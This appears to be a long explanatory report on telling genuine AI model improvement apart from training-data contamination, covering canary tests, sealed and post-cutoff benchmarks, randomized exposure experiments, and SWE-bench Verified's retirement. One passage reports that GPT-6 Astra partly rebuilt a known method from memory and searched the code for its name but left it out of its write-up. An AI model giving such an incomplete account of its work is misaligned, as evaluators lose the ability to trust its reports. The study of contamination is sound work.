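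Even a properly controlled result for Claude would be weak evidence that Anthropic trained on users' chats, which is the mathematician's concern. Urban Dictionary posts are "user-generated", but they are public web pages, and other researchers had already released these sentences in a dataset. Claude could have learned them from either source.

The 0% for Qwen3-32B doesn't show that the sentences were missing from its training data, either. The model may have been trained on them without retaining the exact wording. All four models defined the slang about equally well, so recognising the sentences didn't visibly help with the main task, and the quiz showed at most exposure without contamination.

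### Token probabilities and the order of a dataset

Other tests use the probabilities a model assigns to each token of a text. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability may be a sign of exposure, but it may also mean that the text is a cliché. The tester needs the probabilities for a text she supplies, and even the services that return probabilities often do so only for the tokens the model writes and a few alternatives.

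*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) makes probabilities more informative by comparing different orderings of the same benchmark. The order of the questions in a benchmark usually has no meaning, so a model that has never seen the benchmark should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model that has trained on the published file may. The tester computes the probability of the whole file in its published order, shuffles the questions many times and counts how many shuffled versions are more probable.

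The researchers checked the test by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten benchmarks, most with 500 to 1,000 questions, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. A refined version of the test, which splits each benchmark into parts, gave very strong evidence that the model had trained on those appearing ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion. It found nothing significant for the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies.

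The ordering test suits a benchmark published as a file, but not chats. If a tester entered 1,000 questions in 1,000 separate conversations, the company's data might not preserve their order. The turns within one conversation do have an order, but because that order is meaningful, any competent model would assign it a higher probability than a shuffled version, even one that had never seen the conversation.

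A related test uses the order of the answer options within a single question. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) compared it with two others in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*. For each of four models and two benchmarks, they collected 600 questions the model had answered wrongly. They trained the model on 300 and held out the other 300, then checked how well each test could tell the two groups apart.

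| Sign of leakage | Needs token probabilities? | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly from the last seven words of the question | No | 51–71% |
| The published order of the options is the most probable one | Yes | 78–96% |
| The model can write out at least one of the options by itself | No | 82–100% |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged questions that were actually leaked with the share of leaked questions that the method finds. Calling all 600 questions leaked would score 67%, and the seven-word method did worse than that in four of the eight settings. The last method's success is encouraging because it works on closed models, but the test conditions made detection easier. The leaked questions were repeated ten times at the very end of training, whereas a company might train on a chat once and then on a lot of other text.

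### The central objection

Hidayat and colleagues could measure their errors because they knew which 300 questions were unused. An outsider testing a commercial model usually has no such set. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that this makes most evidence that a model was trained on a particular text unsound. To accuse a company fairly, a user has to know how often her test would give a positive result if the company had not used her text. Measuring this false-positive rate directly would require retraining the model without the text, which no outsider can do.

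Trying the test on other texts that weren't used in training is not an adequate substitute, because the suspect text may be unusual. Suppose half of all models would assign high probability to the mathematician's proof without having trained on it, but none would assign such high probability to any of her comparison texts. The test's measured false-positive rate would be zero, but its true rate for her proof would be 50%.

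Unused texts are also hard to match to the suspect one. The model cannot have seen texts written after its data cutoff, but these mention newer events and ideas, so it may assign them lower probability for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues note that in existing studies of this kind, the older texts are easy to tell from the newer ones without using the model. Current methods largely stop working once researchers remove such differences.

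Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem but creates another, because a company may have finished collecting some sources long before the official cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's latest data is from August 2026, but OpenAI's web crawl ended in about May, so a web page from July would probably be as unseen as one from September.

An author could instead compare her final text with her own unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, and a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason. If she published it, other people may also have quoted or discussed it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include other writing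 about him.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, are more optimistic. They accept that a tester needs comparable unused texts, but think she can often find good enough ones and use them to set the threshold for her test. They tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model correctly predicted the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages that were not in it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. With a closed model, the tester has to judge whether her comparison texts are similar enough and were not used in training. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that any claim of memorisation is only as reliable as that judgement.

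The mathematician could use private notes that she wrote in the same months and never typed into any online service. These would be a better comparison than strangers' papers, but she did not choose at random which problem to discuss with ChatGPT. She may have picked the most important one or the one she had explained most clearly, and either could affect its probability.

Zhang and colleagues allow an exception for long passages that a model reproduces word for word. If a short, unrelated prompt made a later release write out 50 tokens of the mathematician's distinctive explanation, the match would be hard to attribute to chance. She would still have to rule out a public copy and show that the passage came from the model's training rather than from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a search for the right prompt had made Llama 2 13B produce a famous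 quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same kind of search also made it produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

At the other extreme, a detection method may perform no better than guessing. In a test on Llama 3.1 70B reported in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), one method flagged 44.6% of the Wikipedia texts that were in the training data and the same percentage of those that were not.

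### Reworded text escapes the tests

Nearly all of these methods check for exact wording. Golchin and Surdeanu say their quiz estimates only verbatim contamination, and Oren and colleagues say their method cannot rule out other forms. Both could miss a company's training on a paraphrase or translation of a test.

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) proposes a test that depends less on wording. The tester replaces the wrong options in a multiple-choice question with correct answers to other questions. For a question about the capital of France, the options might be Paris, photosynthesis, 1789 and the mitochondrion. This should be much easier for a model that can answer the question without having memorised it. A model that has only memorised which answers are correct may fail to pick the right one, because it has memorised all four as correct. The method needs a whole benchmark,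 so it cannot help someone with one unpublished proof.

The form of training also affects detection. According to Anand, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that brief reinforcement learning could hide earlier contamination from detectors. When the researchers contaminated reasoning models by fine-tuning them on worked solutions, the detectors did little better than chance. If a later model learned the mathematician's method from worked examples, these tests would probably not connect it to her chat.

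### Planting a random string

A user who plans ahead can avoid the central objection by planting a canary, which is a random, meaningless string. If a model later recognizes the string, it was trained on the data that contained it. Because she chooses the string at random, she knows exactly which unused strings are comparable.

Suppose the mathematician generates 1,000 nine-digit reference numbers before her next chat. She picks one at random, types it at the top of the chat and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new release comes out, she measures the probability that the model assigns to each number after the same opening words. If m is the number of strings she held back and k is how many of them score at least as high as the planted one, then

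p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of the 999 scores as high, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001. If four of them do, p = 0.005.

If the model's training had nothing to do with her choice, the planted number is one of 1,000 and has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring higher than all the others. This holds however strangely the model behaves, because any oddity was as likely to favour the planted number as any other. She doesn't need to retrain the model or find texts from the right period. Oren and colleagues' simplest ordering test uses the same formula, and is sound for the same reason if the benchmark's creators shuffled the questions at random before publishing them.

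The calculation depends on a few precautions. She has to make the random choice before the chat and be able to prove it, for example by giving the list to a colleague in a sealed file. None of the other 999 strings may ever go into a chat. She should also decide in advance how many releases to test. If she tests ten, the chance that at least one reaches p = 0.001 by luck is about 1%. The result shows only that the string reached the training data, not how it got there, so she must not post the chat or share it with anyone who might paste it elsewhere.

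A closed model that returns only text requires a different version of the test. She could plant one string in each of 20 chats, then ask the model to pick each planted string from a list that also contains three unused ones. If she chose every planted string at random and the model has seen none of them, it has a one-in-four chance each time and should get about five right. The chance of getting 12 or more right is about 0.1%. Unlike the slang quiz, this test has a known false-positive rate, because no difference in style can reveal which string she planted.

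Canaries can also test whether a company uses data in a particular way. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), the auditor opens ordinary accounts, uploads documents that contain a hidden marker, asks questions about them and rates the replies according to a pattern linked to the marker. The auditor wants to know whether the company trains on the private documents when it is allowed to use only the questions, replies and ratings. If it does, a later model may reproduce the pattern when the marker appears. The test looks for this change in behaviour, so it doesn't require the model to recite any text.

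### Why a used chat may leave no trace

A valid canary test may find nothing even if the company trained on the chat, mainly because a single copy is usually too little to detect. Oren and colleagues could not detect entire benchmarks that appeared once in the training data of a small model, and one chat is far shorter than a benchmark. Later training can also erase what little the model retained.

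The result can depend on where the string appears and when the model sees it. Training may cover only the assistant's side of a dialogue, so she could ask the model to repeat the number in its reply. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuning, warns that early and late insertion can give very different measurements, and that which one leaves more memory depends on the training settings. An outsider knows neither those settings nor when the company used her chat.

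Filtering may remove the canary and leave the rest of the conversation. A nine-digit number looks like an account number, and a string of random letters looks like a password, so a privacy filter could mask either. A human reviewer might also delete the canary as clutter. The model would then train on the mathematician's whole argument without the one detail she could test.

More natural canaries are less likely to be removed. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends having a language model write examples that are unique but resemble the rest of the data, and does this for a model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The mathematician could do something similar by naming an auxiliary function after a surname drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The p-value would be just as valid, as long as she never published the proof with that name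 in it.

Weak traces are even harder to find when an outsider can't see the model's token probabilities. Suppose training raised the probability of a planted number from one in a billion to one in 1,000. An outsider with access to probabilities would see this millionfold increase directly. With text alone, she would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the number even once. Real traces can be far fainter. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's probability for a 50-token passage from a book could count as evidence of memory even when it was as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is too low for anyone to collect enough replies to see the passage.

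The developer has the probabilities and could also simply search its training data for the string. An outsider has to interpret silence. Suppose the mathematician thinks it equally likely that OpenAI did or did not train on her chat. Her canary test would detect such training 10% of the time and would give a false alarm 0.1% of the time. A positive result would raise her estimate from 50% to 99%. A negative result would lower it only to

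(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 47%

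## Which tests separate improvement from exposure?

Outsiders can test for improvement without knowing whether a company trained on their questions. They can use questions that could not have been in the training data, or expose a random half of their questions and check whether a later release does better on that half than on the other. Every such test relies on an assumption, and some of these have become harder to meet as companies release models more often and train on newer data.

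### Questions written after the cutoff

A model cannot have trained on a question that nobody had written when its developer stopped collecting data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to programming in *LiveCodeBench*. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, recorded the date of each contest, and compared models on problems newer than the models' data cutoffs. For models with no published cutoff, they used the release date, which is the safer choice because data collection has to end before launch.

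Problem dates can also help detect contamination. A model from DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward, and GPT-4o did much worse on those from November 2023 onward. If the later problems were simply harder, both models should have slipped in the same month, but DeepSeek's score fell at its release date and GPT-4o's at its stated cutoff. This is good evidence of contamination, though the exact months are uncertain. LeetCode supplied 235 problems over 13 months, or about 18 a month, so a single month's score has a standard error of around 12 points.

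In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis, using questions based on recent contests, research papers, news articles and datasets. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test would turn over roughly every six months, and to keep the newest sixth private for a month. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, gives the same schedule.

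Replacing a sixth of a benchmark's questions each month suits a model whose newest training data is at least six months old. GPT-6 Astra came out four weeks after the latest date in its training data, so only about a sixth of the questions on such a benchmark would have been newer than that data on launch day. A tester could limit the test to those questions, but that would leave about 170 of LiveBench's 1,000.

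A model's stated cutoff may also be a poor guide to what it has seen. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026), a software writer estimates training dates by asking models questions tied to particular times, but warns that few public facts are available to check the estimates. It is still safest to use the release date as the dividing line.

If a test's questions were written after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorized them, but it may have had a lot of practice on the same kind of question. For example, LiveBench includes newly generated logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out who likes which food or hobby from a list of clues. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on such puzzles raised a model's score on unseen ones by 6.5 points.

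Fresh questions also make scores harder to compare over time. White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks, so the test tends to get harder, and an unchanged model would tend to score lower each month. A September release that only matches its predecessor's March score may therefore be the better model.

### Sealed questions

A sealed test is a set of questions that nobody has published or sent to a service that may train on them, so even old questions can still be unseen. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a current example, a benchmark that measures how well models spot grammatical errors and preserve meaning in translation, across 30 languages. The researchers publish the scores on a leaderboard but keep the test items private, releasing only a few examples from outside the live test.

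La Malfa and colleagues pointed out that testing a closed model sends the questions to its developer. If the developer may train on them, the tester can no longer count them as unseen after a single test, even though the developer may never have used them.

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, argued that companies have a strong incentive to search users' inputs for tasks their models do badly and then retrain on them. They believed this had already exposed test data, and pointed out that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of well-known benchmarks. But those benchmarks had been public for years, so ChatGPT could have learned them from the web.

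A tester can make a sealed set last longer by randomly dividing it into batches and using one for each release. With 600 questions, she could test six releases on 100 questions each. Comparisons between releases would be noisier because each release would answer different questions. In the earlier comparison of 60% with 70%, the standard error would rise from 5 points to 6.7. She could instead reuse the whole set through an API whose operator promises not to train on requests, but the questions would stay sealed only if the operator kept that promise.

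Some private tests are partly accessible to a developer whose models they measure. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred expert-level mathematics problems, most of them private. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) note in *First Proof* that OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it did not.

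The way a tester chooses sealed questions can create a false improvement. Burkert and colleagues selected grammar items that were difficult for current leading models, which is a sensible way to keep a test from becoming too easy. But suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the tester keeps the 50 it happens to miss. Its score on those 50 is zero, yet it would get about 25 right if asked again. A new release with the same ability would therefore seem to improve from 0% to about 50%. The tester can avoid this by retesting the old release on the chosen questions and using the second score as the baseline.

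### Twin tests

A twin test is a new set of questions built to match an older set in content and difficulty. If a model does clearly better on the old set than on its twin, exposure is a likely reason.

The best-known example is GSM1k, a test modelled on GSM8k, the standard collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k at the data company Scale AI and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after these checks and a final selection to match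 the size of GSM8k's answers.

A twin test depends on how closely the new problems match the originals, and the researchers checked the match in three ways. They showed people four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close enough to the 20% expected from guessing that the difference could be chance. When given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two models that could not have trained on GSM8k, because they were released before it or trained on older data, did about equally well on both sets.

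Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. The two sets have only roughly 1,200 and 1,300 questions, so a gap of up to about 3 points in a single model could be noise. A consistent drop across a family is therefore stronger evidence than any one model's gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8k questions tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

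Phi-2 did 6% worse on the twin but still solved more than half of it, so a gap did not mean that a model could only recite. Models without a gap may still have seen GSM8k, so a twin test measures contamination rather than exposure. The leading models may have shown no gap because their developers removed GSM8k from the data more carefully, or because the models were good enough at arithmetic not to need the remembered answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and they doubt that Mistral would have cleaned the data for just one of its models.

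To test closed models, the researchers had to send GSM1k through the companies' APIs. They believed companies typically do not train on data sent this way, but held back a few finished questions in case they were wrong. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so a tester can't assume that today's models haven't seen it.

An easier way to make twin problems is to write a program that generates the same problem with new numbers each time. Zhang, Da and colleagues object that this covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics benchmark from October, changes more than the numbers. It has 63 problems that require a model to derive published results, and 43 that alter the physical conditions behind a published result, so repeating the paper's answer to those 43 is not enough. But the altered problems may be harder than the originals,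 so a lower score on them would not by itself indicate contamination.

### The old snapshot beside the new one

If the old snapshot is still available, it is better to run both releases on the same day, with the same prompts, software and marking rules, than to compare the new release with a score recorded months earlier, as testers often do. Changes in the tester's setup then cannot explain a difference in scores. The tester can also use newly written questions without worrying that they are harder than last year's, because both releases answer them.

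White and colleagues keep about two versions of each model family on the LiveBench leaderboard and planned to run up to 50 models on 200 questions every month.

To separate improvement from exposure, the tester needs to give both releases a set of old questions and a set written after the newer release's training cutoff. Running the releases side by side does not remove exposure, because the newer release may have trained on questions that the older one did not.

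| | Old questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 60% | 55% |
| New snapshot | 75% | 62% |
| Rise | 15 points | 7 points |

The extra 8 points on the old questions estimate the additional contamination in the new release. The old questions were already 5 points easier for the old snapshot, but this doesn't affect the estimate if they are also 5 points easier for the new one. The estimate would be wrong if the new release had improved more at the kind of task the old questions contain.

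The design also requires the old snapshot to be unchanged and still running. The tester can check for changes with the methods described earlier. She can compare the two releases only while both are running, so she has to write or collect her fresh questions before the old one is retired.

### Exposing questions at random

Old and fresh questions differ in more than exposure. The strongest design available to an outsider is to choose at random which questions to expose, so that any other differences between the exposed and unexposed questions are due to chance.

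Suppose she writes 400 questions and tests the current release on them through an API with data sharing off. She picks 200 at random, types each into a consumer chatbot with training allowed, and corrects the model's mistakes as an ordinary user might. She keeps the other 200 sealed. When the company brings out a release whose data cutoff falls after those chats, she tests it on all 400, again through the API. These are invented results:

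| | Shown to the chatbot | Kept sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Old release, correct | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| Newly right | 60 | 45 |
| Newly wrong | 10 | 15 |
| New release, correct | 150 (75%) | 130 (65%) |
| Rise | 25 points | 15 points |

Greater ability, a new system prompt or a different marking rule would affect both groups alike, so subtracting one rise from the other removes them. The estimated effect of exposure is 25 − 15 = 10 points. The formula for paired data gives the standard error of each rise:

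shown: √(70 − 50²/200) / 200 = 3.8 points

sealed: √(60 − 30²/200) / 200 = 3.7 points

The standard error of the difference between them is

√(3.8² + 3.7²) = 5.3 points

Even with 400 questions and a 10-point effect, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 20.4 points. It just includes zero, so the tester cannot quite rule out chance.

If the true effect were 10 points, an experiment of this size would produce a statistically significant result slightly less than half the time, so failing to get one was not especially bad luck. To raise the chance to 80%, she would need about 440 questions in each group. Detecting a 5-point effect equally reliably would take nearly 1,800, because halving the effect quadruples the number of questions needed. With 25 questions per group, the standard error would be 15 points.

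She could reduce the noise by ignoring the old release and comparing the two groups on the new release alone. The difference is still 75 − 65 = 10 points, but the standard error is now

√(0.75 × 0.25/200 + 0.65 × 0.35/200) = 4.6 points

and the interval, from about 1 to 19 points, excludes zero. This works because random assignment has already made the groups comparable, and the old release's answers are too weakly related to the new release's answers for subtracting them to help. Either analysis is legitimate if she commits to it beforehand, but she must not choose between them after seeing which one gives a significant result. Testing only the new release also means that the company receives no sealed question until after it has finished training that release, so she does not have to trust its API policy.

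The experiment measures the effect of typing questions into a chatbot, which may be much smaller than the effect of training on them. If the company trained on one chat in every 1,000, chosen at random, there would be an 82% chance that it used none of the 200. The new release would get 65% of the shown questions right without exposure, so perfect recall could add at most 35 points to the average for the questions used. A 10-point gain across all the shown questions would require training on at least 29% of them. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against training on a small sample of chats. The tester could discuss each question in many separate chats, but that would be more like the exposure of a popular benchmark than of one person's private problem.

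Spillover can hide part of the chats' effect, because a correction that teaches the model a general method will improve its answers to sealed questions too. Suppose the new release would have gained 9 points without any of the chats, the methods in the chats added 6 points to both groups, and recall added 10 points to the shown questions. The shown group would rise by 25 points and the sealed group by 15, as in the table. The comparison would recover the 10 points from recall but miss the 6 from the methods. It would have found no effect with Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR puzzles, where both halves gained equally.

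These 6 points count as capability, not contamination, but someone who wants to know whether the company benefited from her chats would include them. To measure them, she could write questions on 40 topics and randomly choose 20 of the topics to expose. Within each exposed topic, she would type in half the questions and seal the rest. Comparing scores on the sealed questions in exposed topics with scores on those in untouched topics would estimate the spillover. The estimate would be noisy because questions on the same topic tend to improve together, so the effective sample size would be closer to 40 than to 400.

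The mathematician cannot run this experiment with a single problem, but a group with many problems could. For example, 200 researchers could each take two unpublished problems and toss a coin to decide which one to discuss with a chatbot. Finding that many problems would be hard, since Abouzaid and colleagues estimate in *First Proof* that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

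### Practice on a type of task

A developer can raise a model's test score by training it on many examples of the same type of task, even if none of the test questions are among them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that it distorts comparisons between models, because one may have trained on far more of these examples than another, though they do not regard it as cheating.

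Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give every model the same task training before comparing them. When they plotted accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against the amount of computation used in pretraining, newer models scored higher than older ones at the same amount of computation. After they adjusted for task training, old and new models followed the same curve. The newer models' apparent advantage at a given amount of computation had come from practice on the type of question in MMLU. Newer models may still be better overall, since developers have also increased the amount of computation.

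In an invented example, an older model scores 50% and a newer one 62%. After the tester trains both on the same 10,000 practice questions, they score 68% and 69%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 1. Someone who will use the newer model without further training still gets the full 12-point advantage, but someone who wants to predict how it will do on an unfamiliar task should expect a much smaller one.

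Post-cutoff, sealed and twin tests cannot detect this kind of practice, since it also helps with unseen questions. Equal task training can, but it requires changing the models' weights, which outsiders can do to a closed model only if the developer sells further training as a service. Even then, the developer controls the training method and may not offer the service for every release. The tester would also have to give the developer thousands of questions and answers of the same type she plans to test.

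A weaker substitute is to put the same worked examples in every prompt. Zhang, Da and colleagues gave each model five from GSM8k. The examples show every model the expected format, but five cannot make up for the thousands a developer may have used in training. For most closed models, the tester can only check whether a gain extends to related tasks, as Spiesberger and colleagues did.

### Tests on unpublished research problems

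Since February 2026, several groups have tested models on research problems whose solutions had never been published. They took different precautions to keep the problems out of training data.

For the first round of First Proof, eleven mathematicians each looked for a question from their own research that they had answered but not yet published. They chose ten, posted them with encrypted answers and released the answers on 13 February. While choosing, they had tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI, with the setting that allows training on their chats turned off. They knew that Google would still keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and they read OpenAI's terms as allowing it to keep de-identified chats for longer. They also acknowledged that publishing the questions made them unusable for later tests.

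OpenAI released an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Outsiders could not run the model, and the organisers had set no rules for how participants should use their systems.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter second round, in which the organisers accepted only systems based on publicly available models and ran every test themselves. They asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the prompts or replies. In preliminary tests under those terms, versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ten problems. The organisers left the stronger ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of these tests because it was not available with zero data retention. They included it in the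 main test, which began on 28 May, when further exposure mattered less because they were about to publish the problems.

About 30 specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one of the four systems, and that the best system got six or seven basically right. With so few problems, a score of six out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The two rounds also used different problems, systems and grading, so comparing them would not show how much models improved between February and June.

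A model can have seen most of a solution even when the problem is unpublished. For example, the contributor of Problem 2 had already published the solution to a similar problem. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting that proof, and several solutions copied its terminology and even its labels without citing it. The systems could fetch papers during the test, so the copying does not show whether they had learned the proof in training or looked it up.

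In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested five systems in October on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day to solve. They separated improvement from prior exposure by running each system with and without web search.

| System | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
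| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The models scored about the same without web search, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. The team ran each system only once per condition, so the small differences between the columns could easily be noise.

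Chandra and colleagues took looser precautions than First Proof. They ran the tests through APIs and asked contributors for answers that nobody could look up, but some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the researchers accept that they cannot rule out leaks. One result counts against leaked answers as the main explanation for GPT-6 Astra's score. The researchers at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained errors and that the model was right. A model that had memorised those solutions would probably have repeated the errors.

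The test is of little use for measuring improvement after GPT-6 Astra. A later release can solve at most one more problem, and because the researchers have published all 50, it may have trained on them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a new way of training a model. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was public, so a newer release could have seen the answer even with data sharing turned off. The test therefore depended on choosing models trained before the paper appeared and cutting off their internet access.

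GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 met that condition. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Before Epoch AI published the results, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both models showed signs of having memorised its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the supplied code for the method's name but did not mention SDPO in its write-up. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that OpenAI's models had become much better at inventing training methods within a few months.

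Owen and Bye also reran Fable 5 after giving it the text of the SDPO paper. Giving an older model the answer shows how much it gains from having it, which is a useful check on any test that a newer release may have seen. None of the models matched the original result, even with the paper in the prompt or in memory. Exposure could therefore give a model only part of what it needed to succeed, because carrying out the idea was difficult as well as thinking of it.

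Another way to avoid prior exposure is a shadow evaluation, in which researchers give an AI agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes plans to repeat such evaluations regularly. Each round will need new papers, and some will be harder than others, so measuring progress between rounds will still require running an older model on the new questions.

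## How are many releases placed on one scale?

Two releases can't be tested side by side once the developer withdraws the older one, as OpenAI did with the early versions of ChatGPT. A benchmark also can't show which of the leading models is better once they all score close to 100%, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Following progress from 2023 to 2026 therefore requires joining many short series of results.

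### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can stop being useful well before scores reach 100%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden automated tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, and developers came to quote scores on it at most launches. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and urged other companies to do the same.

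OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description. In one task, the tests look for a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

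If no model could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so under that assumption a better model could fairly beat it by at most 2.7 points.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software under repair, had added such a parameter at about version 4.1. A model could get this hidden requirement from memory but not from skill alone, so prior exposure was an advantage on the flawed tasks. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise. They don't prove that exposure caused the rise, because earlier record holders may have solved many of the same tasks in the same way.

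OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

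This is convincing evidence of exposure in all three models. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure, because OpenAI does not report how many points the memorized material added. The case for retiring the benchmark does not depend on that claim, since a further rise in scores would have been nearly impossible to interpret.

OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the old benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. It substantially upgraded its agent software for them in February 2026, so its results from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

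### Linking tests through the models they share

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join such series with a method similar to the one exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. They assume that

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For a benchmark with slope 1 and difficulty 0, the formula gives these scores:

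| Capability C | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Each one-unit step in capability adds fewer points to the score than the last, so a rise from 73% to 88% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. Near the top of the curve, a point or two of noise greatly changes the estimated capability.

A tester can link two tests through models that have taken both. Suppose release A scores 73% on this old test and release B scores 88%, which puts their capabilities at 1 and 2. On a harder new test they score 12% and 27%. Solving the formula for a × (C − D) gives −2 for A and −1 for B. A one-unit difference in capability changes this value by one, so the new test's slope, a, is 1. B is therefore one unit below the test's difficulty, so D is 3. After the developer withdraws A and B, a later release takes only the new test and scores 50%, which puts its capability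 at 3. The tester can now compare it with A, although they never took the same test.

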